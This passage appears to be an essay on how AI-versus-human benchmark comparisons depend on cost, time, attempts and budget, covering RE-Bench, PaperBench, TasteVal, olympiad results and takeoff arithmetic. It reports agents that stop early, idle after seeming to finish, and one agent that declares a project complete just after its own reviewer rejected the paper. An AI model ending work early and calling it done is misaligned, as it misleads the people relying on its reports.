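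By 2026, AI had become cheaper than people on these puzzles. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a verified score of 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, about a tenth of the human price. The AI price fell about 50-fold if measured from $27 and almost 60,000-fold if measured from $30,000, although the systems had different scores and may not have faced the same puzzles.

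### How fast the price of a finished task falls

An employer who reads an equal-cost result a year late needs to know how much prices have changed. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. It attributes about a factor of 3 per year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Over the same period, the price of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

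Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a similar rate of decline. It replies to the philosopher Toby Ord's point that graphs of the length of tasks AI can do leave out the cost of the work. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to answer 27% of them, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Total cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold in a year. Epoch AI adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so part of the decline may not carry over to ordinary work.

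*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline. Zhu matched 21,024 list prices to a scale of model ability and estimated that the price of a token at constant ability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. It didn't fall at all in the last seven months. Zhu has withdrawn an earlier version's result for the price of a completed task. According to the current version, the data can't show whether that price rose or fell, mainly because the token counts come from a single measurement in summer 2026.

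Zhu's paper therefore isn't evidence that finished tasks have stopped getting cheaper. It also cites a newer Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu can't test that estimate because the per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models it is based on.

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The estimates of 5 to 13 times follow the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, so they suit an employer who will switch to any model that does the job. Zhu's 40% describes list prices across the whole market. Zhu also found that the prices of the same models, followed from month to month, fell only about 7% a year, which is closer to what an employer who never switches would see.

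In the invented job, the price of an attempt has to fall from $200 to $89. That takes four to six months if prices fall by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, about 19 months if they fall by 40% a year, and more than a decade if they fall by 7% a year.

Today's prices may also be too low to last. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported in March that competition had pushed AI companies to price aggressively, and that OpenAI expected to burn $14 billion during the year. But it also put Anthropic's margins at about 40% in 2025, up from −94% the year before.

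Token prices matter less when people review the work. GDPval's savings would hardly have changed if GPT-5 had been free. Experiments were the main cost in most of METR's NanoGPT runs, so a tenfold fall in token prices would have cut the total cost by between 9% and 27%. An equal-cost result goes out of date fastest when a program can check the answer and the agent's costs are almost all tokens.

### When the cheaper worker doesn't get the job

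One objection to comparing AI with humans at equal cost is that an employer may keep the person even if the AI is cheaper. Computing capacity is limited, and its owner will use it where it earns most. A chip that could replace a worker paid $800 might earn $2,000 if used for something else.

In an open market, this competition should raise the price of computing until an equal-cost comparison reflects it. The objection is stronger inside a company that rations its own chips and charges its teams less for them than they are worth. The remedy is to price computing at the value of its best alternative use. If the computing behind a $50 attempt could earn $100 elsewhere, the invented AI gets eight attempts for $800 instead of 16 and succeeds on 69% of jobs, so the expert again wins narrowly.

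It is unclear how long this scarcity will last. Epoch AI argued in October 2026 that the current expansion of computing could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. That would weaken the argument that only the most valuable jobs will get an agent, although demand for agents may also grow.

For jobs that need near-certain success, the comparison should include the cost of mistakes. In the example of the $5 attempt, if the reviewer misses one in twenty bad results, a single try lets a bad result through on 2.5% of jobs. If a person doing the same job never made such mistakes, the AI route would stop being cheaper once each mistake cost more than $7,000. People do make mistakes, so the real threshold is higher, but in medicine or engineering a single error can easily cost more than that.

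In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) build a mathematical model in which an organisation replaces a worker when doing so lowers its risk-adjusted cost. The risks include unreliable work, broken rules and a damaged reputation. An organisation may therefore make different decisions about two equally able AI systems, and it may keep both people and AI because their risks differ. The model contains no data, and its main results rest on the assumption that the cost of AI ability grows no faster than the cost of human skill. It is useful mainly for showing that an employer can count the risk of unreliable work as part of the cost, rather than as a separate reason to ignore cost.

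This works less well where a rule requires a qualified person, or where nobody can estimate the loss from a rare failure. The cost formula also includes human pay only for the jobs the AI fails, which may not match how employers pay people. The hypothetical AI fails on a quarter of jobs however much is spent on it, so someone has to be available for those. If that person is on a full salary and has no other work, the employer pays for the AI and saves no wages.

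## Equal time: questions of speed and takeoff

Some decisions depend more on when the work is finished than on what it costs. A company with a security hole in its software needs to repair it before attackers find it, and a laboratory racing a competitor wants to release its model first. In such cases, an equal-cost comparison can favor the wrong choice. In the invented job, the expert wins at equal cost but needs eight hours, while the AI passes the expert's success rate after three.

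Performance curves plotted against time show an AI's lead in both score and speed, and one lead can be large while the other is small. In the invented example, the AI succeeds on 75% of jobs after eight hours and the expert on 70%, so the AI's score is 1.07 times as high. But the AI reaches 70% in three hours instead of eight, which makes it 2.7 times as fast. Someone with a deadline needs the scores at that deadline. Someone who asks which side finishes first, or how much faster research would go, needs the time each side takes to reach the same score.

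### RE-Bench

METR published RE-Bench, the best-known equal-time comparison on AI research, in November 2024. The benchmark has seven environments, each an open-ended machine-learning problem with a scoring function, such as making a program for graphics processors run faster. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts and compared them with attempts by agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, both now long out of date.

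With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a yearly survey of AI results, reports the two-hour and 32-hour figures.

However, nobody worked on a problem for 32 hours. METR extended the curves using best-of-k, which divides a total budget of T hours into k = T/t attempts of t hours each and keeps the best score. The human score at 32 hours is the best of four eight-hour attempts. An agent's score at eight hours could come from one long run or the best of 16 half-hour runs.

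The main RE-Bench result compares humans and agents at equal total working time, not equal elapsed time. Four experts working in parallel could complete 32 hours of work in one eight-hour day, and 64 half-hour agent runs could finish in 30 minutes. Part of the human gain between eight and 32 hours also comes from taking the best of several experts' attempts. If one expert attempt in four reaches a given score, the chance that at least one of four attempts reaches it is 1 − 0.75^4, or 68%, even though no one works longer than eight hours. METR also plotted the results against elapsed time and money, but the usually quoted figures come from the chart of total time.

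The score can also depend on how an evaluator divides the total time among attempts. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested two newer models on machine-learning engineering with limits of up to 12 hours per attempt. Single attempts kept improving as the limit rose, but the best result from a total of six hours hardly improved once the limit per attempt reached three hours.

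### What the two-hour result leaves out

A reader who sees only the two-hour figure could conclude that AI beats experts at AI research. A picture caption at AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, comes close to this claim. It describes "AI agents outperforming humans in 2024 benchmark launch tasks" without giving a time budget. The caption would be false for the same agents and tasks at eight hours.

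The two-hour figure has other weaknesses as evidence about research. All the human attempts lasted eight hours, so the two-hour human score measures people a quarter of the way through their work. The starting solution METR supplied scores zero, and an expert who is still reading the code hasn't improved on it yet. Dividing by a human score close to zero gives a large ratio. "Four times the score" also doesn't mean four times the speed, and most research projects take longer than two hours.

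Quoting the 32-hour figure as a fact about current AI can mislead readers in the other direction. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) avoids both mistakes by dating the pattern. It says that agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than experts on short time budgets and worse on long ones.

### PaperBench

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern over a longer period. They asked agents to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers without seeing the original code, and graded the work against detailed checklists. They also recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. OpenAI's o1 worked for 36 hours, and the team graded its work at five points during that time.

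The o1 agent took an early lead, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, but were ahead after 24 hours. On three of the papers they reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

The two sides weren't matched exactly. The human score is the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average. The people could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. The difference between 48 and 36 hours probably matters less, because raising o1's limit from 12 hours to 36 increased its average score only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

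### Newer results

A model is ahead in the newest equal-time comparison on AI research tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and models choose experiments and interpret the results. A separate coding agent ran the experiments for both, so neither could gain by programming faster. Each run could use one H100 graphics processor for up to 40 hours, within a total time limit of 120 hours. At least two of 24 experts attempted each of eight tasks, and the best expert attempt became the human baseline.

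Jaffe and Sherburn measured speed by comparing how much processor time an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the evidence that the model leads the expert is fairly good, but the size of the lead is very uncertain.

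The hypothetical AI cost more than the expert at equal time, but in TasteVal, Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an average expert run. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that spending as much on the model as on the expert could substantially improve its result, so an equal-time comparison may understate what AI can do in this case.

The multiplier counts only the hours when the graphics processor was busy. Time spent thinking or waiting for the coding agent counts only toward the 120-hour limit, so a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean that the model finished 2.3 times sooner.

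The TasteVal trend also depends on the measure used. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months. The final score relative to the expert has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Forecasts of research speed should use the multiplier, and forecasts of the quality of the work when time runs out should use the final score.

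Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, which may favor models. There is less evidence on open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agent handled all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both of its manuscripts.

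The original authors had spent months on their papers, so this wasn't an equal-time comparison. Still, the results suggest that time wasn't the main obstacle. In both runs, the agent dropped its most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that several more weeks would have made little difference.

### How takeoff arguments use speed

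In arguments about takeoff, AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. How sharply progress accelerates depends on the calendar time each round takes. If a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop and AI makes the work 2.4 times as fast, the next generation takes five months. An equal-cost comparison doesn't measure how much faster AI makes the work.

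AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanies a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, defines a milestone called the superhuman coder that depends on the number of agents as well as their speed. A company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and the agents must, on average, do the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Speed means the time taken to finish a task, so an agent that writes code quickly but spends days fixing it may not qualify. The tasks include carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

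Each part of the definition rules out a kind of system that would speed up research less than it might seem. A very fast system might be so expensive that the company could run only a few copies. Thousands of slow agents would help little with steps that must be done in sequence. Without the limit on computing power, the agents could use up the chips needed to run the experiments they were coding. To meet the definition, a company with 200 research engineers would need 6,000 agents. If coding work could be divided perfectly, those agents would do as much work as 180,000 engineers who were each as good as the company's best.

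But research can't be divided perfectly, and coding is only part of it. Suppose a team spends 40% of a project's time waiting for experiments to finish, and AI does everything else 30 times as fast. Let w be the share of time spent waiting and s the speed-up of the remaining work. The project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w) / s).

With these numbers, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.4 + 0.02), or about 2.4. A ten-month project would still take 4.2 months, four of them spent waiting. This formula is known as Amdahl's law. The shares in the table are invented, but they show how much the speedup depends on waiting time.

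| Share of time spent waiting | Other work 5 times as fast | Other work 30 times as fast | Other work instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 40% | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

When teams wait 40% of the time, going from agents that are five times as fast to agents that are 30 times as fast would speed up the project by only about a quarter, even though an equal-time coding benchmark would show a sixfold improvement.

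The formula assumes the AI must wait for the same experiments as people do. A researcher who chooses experiments better needs fewer of them, and TasteVal measures this skill. If the multiplier of 2.3 applied to a real project, waiting would fall from 40% to about 17% of the original project time, and the overall speed-up would rise from 2.4 to 5.2. The 95% interval for the multiplier gives a speed-up between 2.7 and 9.0. These figures are rough because a result from eight small tasks may not carry over to work at a leading laboratory.

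Jaffe and Sherburn did something similar when they put their estimates into the AI Futures Model, a published forecasting model of AI progress. The probability that better choice of experiments alone would set off a runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and it depends on a three-month doubling time measured over less than a year. The slower trend in final scores would give much less reason to move the date.

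### Whether money is the better scale

METR considers spending a more informative scale than time, even for AI research, because a laboratory pays for people, agents and experiments out of one budget. An agent's speed also depends partly on how much its user spends. When METR let agents run experiments in parallel on four machines instead of one, the agents waited less and, by an informal estimate, used their token budget about twice as fast. An evaluator could therefore make an AI look faster just by renting more hardware. METR accepts that an evaluator could measure performance against calendar time, but says they would then need to fix the budget for everything else or convert it into dollars.

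A laboratory with plenty of money may still be short of time. If a training run takes three weeks and the next decision depends on its result, hiring more people won't bring the decision forward. TasteVal gives a reason why more chips may not help much either. More time allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round, so two hours on one processor and one hour on two cost the same but aren't equally useful to a researcher.

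Comparing AI with humans at equal cost can also hide differences in speed, which matter for takeoff. If an AI did the same research as a human team at the same price but 30 times as fast, the two would tie at every budget. But a laboratory that switched to the AI would get its next result in a day instead of a month.

This reply is right about single projects but weaker over a longer period. At the same price per result, the faster AI would use up a year's research budget in about 12 days. To keep up that pace, the laboratory would have to spend 30 times as much each year. With a fixed annual budget, the number of results per year can rise only by the factor by which the cost of each falls.

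METR's scale therefore suits a laboratory deciding how to divide its budget, while time is better for predicting when a particular result will arrive. An argument about takeoff needs both scales, because it depends on the faster pace continuing from one generation of models to the next. AI 2027's definition accounts for both by requiring a speed-up that a company could sustain with 5% of its computing power.

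METR notes that dividing a dollar amount by a wage gives a figure in human hours, but that this is awkward if much of the money goes to experiments. The $3,300 expenditure horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 equals 22 hours of labor at $150 an hour. But most of the money in the agents' runs went to graphics processors, so the figure doesn't show how long the agent or a person would take.

### Working hours and elapsed hours

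An agent can work through the night, while a person with a full-time job works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. For a task that takes a person two hours, this hardly matters. But a person who starts a task of 40 working hours at 9 a.m. on Monday finishes at 5 p.m. on Friday, 104 hours later. An agent that needs 60 hours for the same task takes more working hours but finishes on Wednesday evening. Elapsed time is the right measure of who finishes first.

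PaperBench counted hours in a way that fits neither definition. Participants worked part-time for up to four weeks and logged their hours on a timesheet, including hours when their computers ran experiments overnight. Spread over four weeks, 48 logged hours is an average of 12 per week. At that pace, participants would have reached the 24-hour mark, where they were ahead of o1, after two weeks, more than 12 days after o1 would have finished.

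Someone who needed a partial replication within two days should therefore have chosen o1, even though the published curves show people ahead from 24 hours onward. The participants' delay reflects their schedules more than their ability, since people working full-time could have reached the same point in three or four days.

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the agent works, so despite its name it isn't an equal-time comparison either.

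### Time allowed and time used

An agent given the same time limit as a human may not use all of it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents how long to work on a task, from about a minute to 60 hours, and let them stop when they chose. Claude Fable 5.1 missed the requested time by a typical factor of 2.9 and GPT-6 Astra by a factor of 1.2. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Fable worked 1.9 times as long and Astra 12.1 times. Even a run of the right length may include idle time. *AgentTime* reviewed 158 Astra runs and found 14 in which the agent appeared to finish and then slept.

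The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also left resources unused. In both main runs, the agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget for model use, although it could check its spending and the time remaining. In one run, it declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected the paper again. For a paper on the personas of language models, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

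A model that stops early can look less able than it is. Starace and colleagues prevented their agent from ending a run early and rewrote its instructions to encourage work in small steps. With the same 12-hour limit, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, so forcing an agent to continue doesn't always help, though the new instructions may have caused some of the change.

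The length of a time limit can affect an agent that never reaches it. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours. The models' average time use ranged from 8% to 95% of the limit, and 91% of runs ended because the agent chose to submit its work. The Claude models stopped after about the same share of the limit, whether it was short or long. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2 under short limits, but Fable led by 54.6% to 44.2% under the full limit. The benchmark had no human participants, but its results suggest that evaluators comparing AI with people can't safely estimate an agent's one-hour score from the first hour of a ten-hour run.

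The difference between time allowed and time used may also explain why studies disagree about whether more time helps. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asked agents to write training tasks for another model. Raising the limit from 45 minutes to 180 increased one agent's score from 0.184 to 0.541, because the agent had time to test its draft tasks on the other model and adjust their difficulty. *Into the Unknown* (2026) compared research submissions from nine agents on 15 papers and found no evidence that longer runs produced better work. Those agents decided when to stop, and an agent may run longer because it is stuck. *AutoDataBench* is better evidence about the effect of extra time because it changed the limit.

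How an evaluator should treat early stopping depends on who will use the result. A manager who plans to leave an agent alone overnight needs to know what it delivers when it can stop on its own. A laboratory trying to speed up its research would restart an agent that stopped too soon, so a test for that purpose should restart it too. Either way, the evaluator should report the time allowed, the time used and why the run ended. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, again allowing six days, the agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

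## Equal attempts: questions of reliability on a single try

An equal-attempts comparison with one try each measures how often the first answer is right. Users need to know this when a mistake can't be undone or when they can't check the answer. An agent with time and money left can rewrite a program that fails its tests, but it can't call back a payment sent to the wrong account. Someone who needs a letter in a language she can't read gains little from a second translation, because she can't tell which is better. The invented AI succeeds on 20% of jobs at the first try and the expert on 70%, and it doesn't matter how cheaply or quickly the AI could try again.

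This question is narrower than those about cost and speed because it matters only when no reviewer can stop a bad answer before it does harm. If a reviewer can, the user can pay for another attempt, and the choice between the AI and the expert depends on cost again.

### One success in eight, or eight out of eight

The formula used for the invented job, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. The chance that all k succeed is p^k.

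With p = 0.8 and k = 8, the first formula gives more than 99.99%, which is the relevant figure for a programmer who runs eight attempts at a repair and keeps one that passes the tests. The second formula gives 17%, which is the relevant figure for a shop that lets the system decide eight refunds without review and needs all eight to be right.

| Success on one try | At least one of eight | All eight |
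|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | over 99.99% | 17% |
| 95% | over 99.99% | 66% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 92% |

The last three systems perform almost identically with eight tries and a checker, but very differently without a checker. To get all eight tries right 99% of the time, a system would need to succeed on 99.87% of single tries.

The second formula needs care when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the system always succeeds on 80% of tasks and never on the rest. If the shop gives it eight different refunds chosen at random, the chance that all eight are right is still 17%. But if an evaluator runs one randomly chosen task eight times, the chance of eight successes is 80%, and so is the chance of at least one. Evaluators can't detect this pattern with one try per task. The pattern matters to users because they can learn not to give such a system the tasks it always fails.

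### Fifty submissions and ten thousand

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. In 2024, contestants had ten hours for six problems and could submit up to 50 programs per problem. The contest's judging software scores each submission, and contestants keep their best score on each part of a problem.

OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model trained further for the contest, under the same limits. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the system wrote 10,000 candidate programs per problem and then had to choose 50. It ran the candidates on test inputs it had written, grouped them by their outputs, and ranked the groups, partly with a learned scoring function. OpenAI's researchers also calculated what other ways of submitting would have scored, and later tried an early version of o3 on the same problems.

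| System | Submissions per problem | How it chose them | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Its own ranking | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | The 50 of 1,024 that used most compute | 395.64 |

A gold medal took about 360 points. The 213 points put o1-ioi at the 49th percentile, so OpenAI could say that the system did about as well as a typical contestant under the contestants' own limits. The 362 points support the claim that o1-ioi's candidates included enough good programs for a gold medal, but the system couldn't pick them out without the judge. Its own ranking recovered only about a quarter of the difference in score between picking at random and submitting everything.

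Only someone with a complete set of tests could use o1-ioi as a gold-level programmer. Even 213 points probably overestimates what someone without tests would get, because the system stopped working on a part of a problem once the judge had accepted a solution, and it used solved parts to rule out candidates for harder ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a later system that made fuller use of the judge. It wrote 40 candidates per round after reading the verdicts on its earlier submissions, for up to 50 rounds, and reached a gold-level score on the 2025 problems.

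Human contestants see their scores too, so giving both sides 50 submissions is a fair way to decide who would win the contest. But the resulting score doesn't measure how often a first submission is right, because resubmitting with feedback can raise it. McFadyen and colleagues' models scored higher when they could resubmit answers and learn whether each was correct.

The o3 result shows that a later system can achieve within the limit on attempts what an earlier one achieved only by exceeding it. OpenAI ran the o3 test after the contest, but the problems were newer than the model's training data.

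### The gold medals of 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is closer to a single-try test. Contestants write proofs for six problems over two days, with three problems and four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points. Contestants aren't told during the exam whether a proof is right.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its system had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold-medal threshold. Both companies said that their systems had read the official problems and written proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour sessions. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) says that Google's system used "parallel thinking", exploring and combining several possible solutions before giving a final answer. IMO coordinators graded Google's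 proofs. OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its proofs, and they had to agree on each grade.

In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl argued that the comparison with students wasn't entirely fair because AI models often write several solutions and grade them to choose the strongest. She compared this to several students working separately and then meeting to choose one solution to hand in, and said human scores would probably rise if contestants could do the same. She also quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who said the organisation could not validate the methods, including how much compute was used and whether humans were involved, or confirm that the results could be reproduced.

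Google's grading was more independent than OpenAI's, but Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO reviewed only the proofs, not the system or the process behind it. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Davis and Marcus (2025) make the stronger claim that the system ran under IMO supervision.

Terence Tao, himself an IMO gold medallist, made a broader argument. Tao wrote that what an AI tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help it gets and with how people report the results. In the rest of his thread, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces, he imagined a team leader who changes the rules for a country's six students. The leader might:

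- give them several days per question, or put them in a machine that makes months pass for them during the exam;
- rewrite the questions, suggest promising approaches, or allow textbooks, software and the internet;
- let all six work on the same problem together;
- collect six solutions to each problem and submit only the best;
- withdraw the team without telling anyone if no solution is good enough.

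The students would still write every proof themselves. But Tao thought students who couldn't count on a bronze medal under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these. He advised against simple comparisons among AI models, or between models and contestants, unless somebody other than the competitors had chosen the test method. He also declined to comment on self-reported results if the companies hadn't disclosed their method before the contest, and said he wasn't referring to any one result.

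Some evidence suggests that procedure matters this much. Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro model averaged 13 points in an independent test on the 2025 IMO problems. Davis and Marcus report that Yichen Huang and Lin Yang got the same model to solve five of the six with a multi-step procedure, although Huang and Yang gave it hints specific to two of the problems. Their paper *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* describes a version of the procedure that checks and revises its proofs and works with models from three companies.

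Tao's last example, the silent withdrawal, affects what readers can learn even if every announced result is honest. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of solving each of five problems. It solves all five in only 0.8^5, or 33%, of its attempts. If eight laboratories each enter such a system and only the successful ones announce a score, there is a 96% chance that at least one will announce five solved problems. Readers who see only the announcements would think these systems far more reliable than they are. Student results don't have this gap because the IMO publishes the marks of contestants who score zero on a problem, as *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* points out.

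### The case for the companies

OpenAI's researchers said that they used parallel computing, but not how much. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Noam Brown said the team had scaled it up with a multi-agent system but probably couldn't say much about the exact techniques. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), his colleagues Alexander Wei and Sheryl Hsu stressed that the methods were general and not designed for the contest. The team published the proofs in the model's own awkward style, although ChatGPT could have made them more readable.

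*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but argues that they matter mainly for comparing AI models with each other. Even with almost all of his changes to the rules, nearly every high-school student would still score zero. This is a good reply to the claim that generous conditions explain the whole result. It is less useful for comparing the systems with gold medallists, because Tao's argument is about students who are already good enough to compete.

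Another reply is that the conditions matter less if the question is whether AI can solve such problems at all. Epoch AI took this view before the 2025 contest. Google's 2024 system had needed days of computing to reach a silver-medal score, but Epoch AI argued that engineers can usually make a working system faster later. Google met the time limit in 2025, though with a different kind of system. A claim that AI matched the contestants under their own rules, however, also depends on the conditions.

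The score also gave little new information. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. A different set of six might have given the same systems a noticeably different score.

### The perfect scores of 2026

A year later, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social-media company RedNote (also called Xiaohongshu), scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 problems. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes it as the smallest of a family of three. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that Huawei also claimed a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. According to the companies, their models received the problems after the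 students' exam and worked under a time limit without human help.

The published accounts give neither the number of attempts nor the amount of computing. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) explains that RedNote built an internal system around a branch of the model, which wrote proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. OpenAI said its 2025 system used no tools, so the rise from 35 to 42 points doesn't show how much the models themselves improved. It also doesn't show what someone would get by asking RedNote's released model for a single proof. RedNote promised a technical report within a week of the model's launch but had not published it by 17 August.

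Even a perfect score on six problems is limited evidence of reliability. A system with a 61% chance of solving each one would get all six right about one time in 20. To measure reliability, the company would have to run the whole system several times on more problems and report every result.

Some organisers have begun to set the test conditions themselves. In July 2025, a member of the IOI's committee described the backlash at the IMO as a cautionary tale, and the committee's *IC 2025 Jul Minutes* (2025) list lack of transparency as one of the main concerns. *IMO 2025* (2025) called for an arbiter outside the AI companies to set and publish the test conditions. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence did much of this for its 2026 contest for AI models. Under its rules (IOAI, 2026), each entry had six hours for three problems on each of two days and could make up to 50 submissions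 per problem, all run in the same scoring environment. These rules limit submissions, but a company could still write thousands of drafts before choosing one to submit.

### Whether drafts count as attempts

The main disagreement behind Riehl's objection is whether those drafts should count. A student may fill pages of scrap paper with failed ideas before handing in a proof, and nobody counts each idea as an attempt. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* makes a similar case for AI, comparing parallel processes to the many neurons that fire at once in a human brain. On this view, internal attempts are only a way of thinking, and an evaluator should count only submitted answers.

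Counting several drafts as one attempt is right if the system chooses its own answer, because its score then includes its mistakes in choosing. Suppose a system writes eight drafts, each with a 30% chance of being right. At least one is right 94% of the time. If the system recognises a right draft in 60% of those cases, it submits a right answer 57% of the time, which is the success rate a user can expect from asking once. Writing more drafts raises this figure only if the system can also pick out the good ones, as Brown and colleagues found in a mathematics test.

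Riehl's comparison with a group of students still matters for questions about efficiency. Six copies of a model working for 4.5 hours do 27 hours of work, much as RE-Bench's best-of-k scores combined the work of several people or agents. A user who wants a correct proof may not care, but someone who asks whether the AI is a more efficient mathematician than a student needs to know how many copies ran and what they cost. An equal-cost comparison is impossible because the computing is undisclosed, though this doesn't cast doubt on proofs that graders have accepted.

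The reply fails if something outside the system chooses the answer. This happened with the 10,000 submissions at the IOI, where the judge found the good programs. In *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), Cline, which makes a coding agent, describes running several models more than once on the 2026 IMO problems and keeping each model's best score on each problem. An entrant would need to know the marks in advance to choose those answers. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each of six problems, it would solve three on average in one attempt at the exam, but 5.6 if the best of four attempts at each problem counted.

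A person can also act as the outside checker. Wei told Sequoia Capital that he had checked some of the OpenAI model's proofs by hand before the graders saw them. This wouldn't have affected the result if the team had already committed to submitting those proofs whatever he found. If he could have rejected a proof and run the model again, the score would have partly reflected his judgement.

As a practical rule, a system may use a checker freely if users will have the same checker before they act on the answer. Public test cases that come with a programming problem meet this condition. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, also meet it if the user can state the problem in the program's language. A system that keeps writing proofs until the proof assistant accepts one can be very reliable on a single submission, but comparing it with IMO contestants would still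 be unfair because they have only pen and paper.

A count of right answers also treats a wrong answer the same as no answer, and the difference matters when there is no second try. At the IMO, a worthless proof and a blank page both score zero. On the sixth problem in 2025, OpenAI's system used a lot of computing and then returned "No answer". For someone about to send a payment or sign off a bridge design, a wrong answer may be far worse than none, so the evaluator should report the two separately. In OpenAI's case, the report would show that the system was right on all five of the problems it answered.

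## No limit: questions of capability ceilings and risk

A government deciding whether a new AI model is dangerous needs to know the most that somebody could do with it. The model's price and its success rate on a single try matter less, because an attacker may have the money and patience for many tries. A success in a test is strong evidence that the model can do a task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. If a model needs 8 million tokens for a task and the evaluator stops it after 1 million, the evaluator records the same zero as for a model that would never have succeeded.

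Any error from a tight budget therefore understates what a model can do. With a checker, a performance curve never falls as the budget grows, so the score at one budget is a lower bound on the score at every larger budget. An employer who relies on a score that is too low misses a saving, while a regulator may approve a model without knowing what it can do. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, finding dangerous capabilities requires testing models at the upper limit of their abilities.

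The human result matters less here than in the other comparisons, because the regulator wants to know whether the AI can do the task at all. The time an expert takes is mainly useful as a measure of how hard the task is.

### How much a larger budget adds

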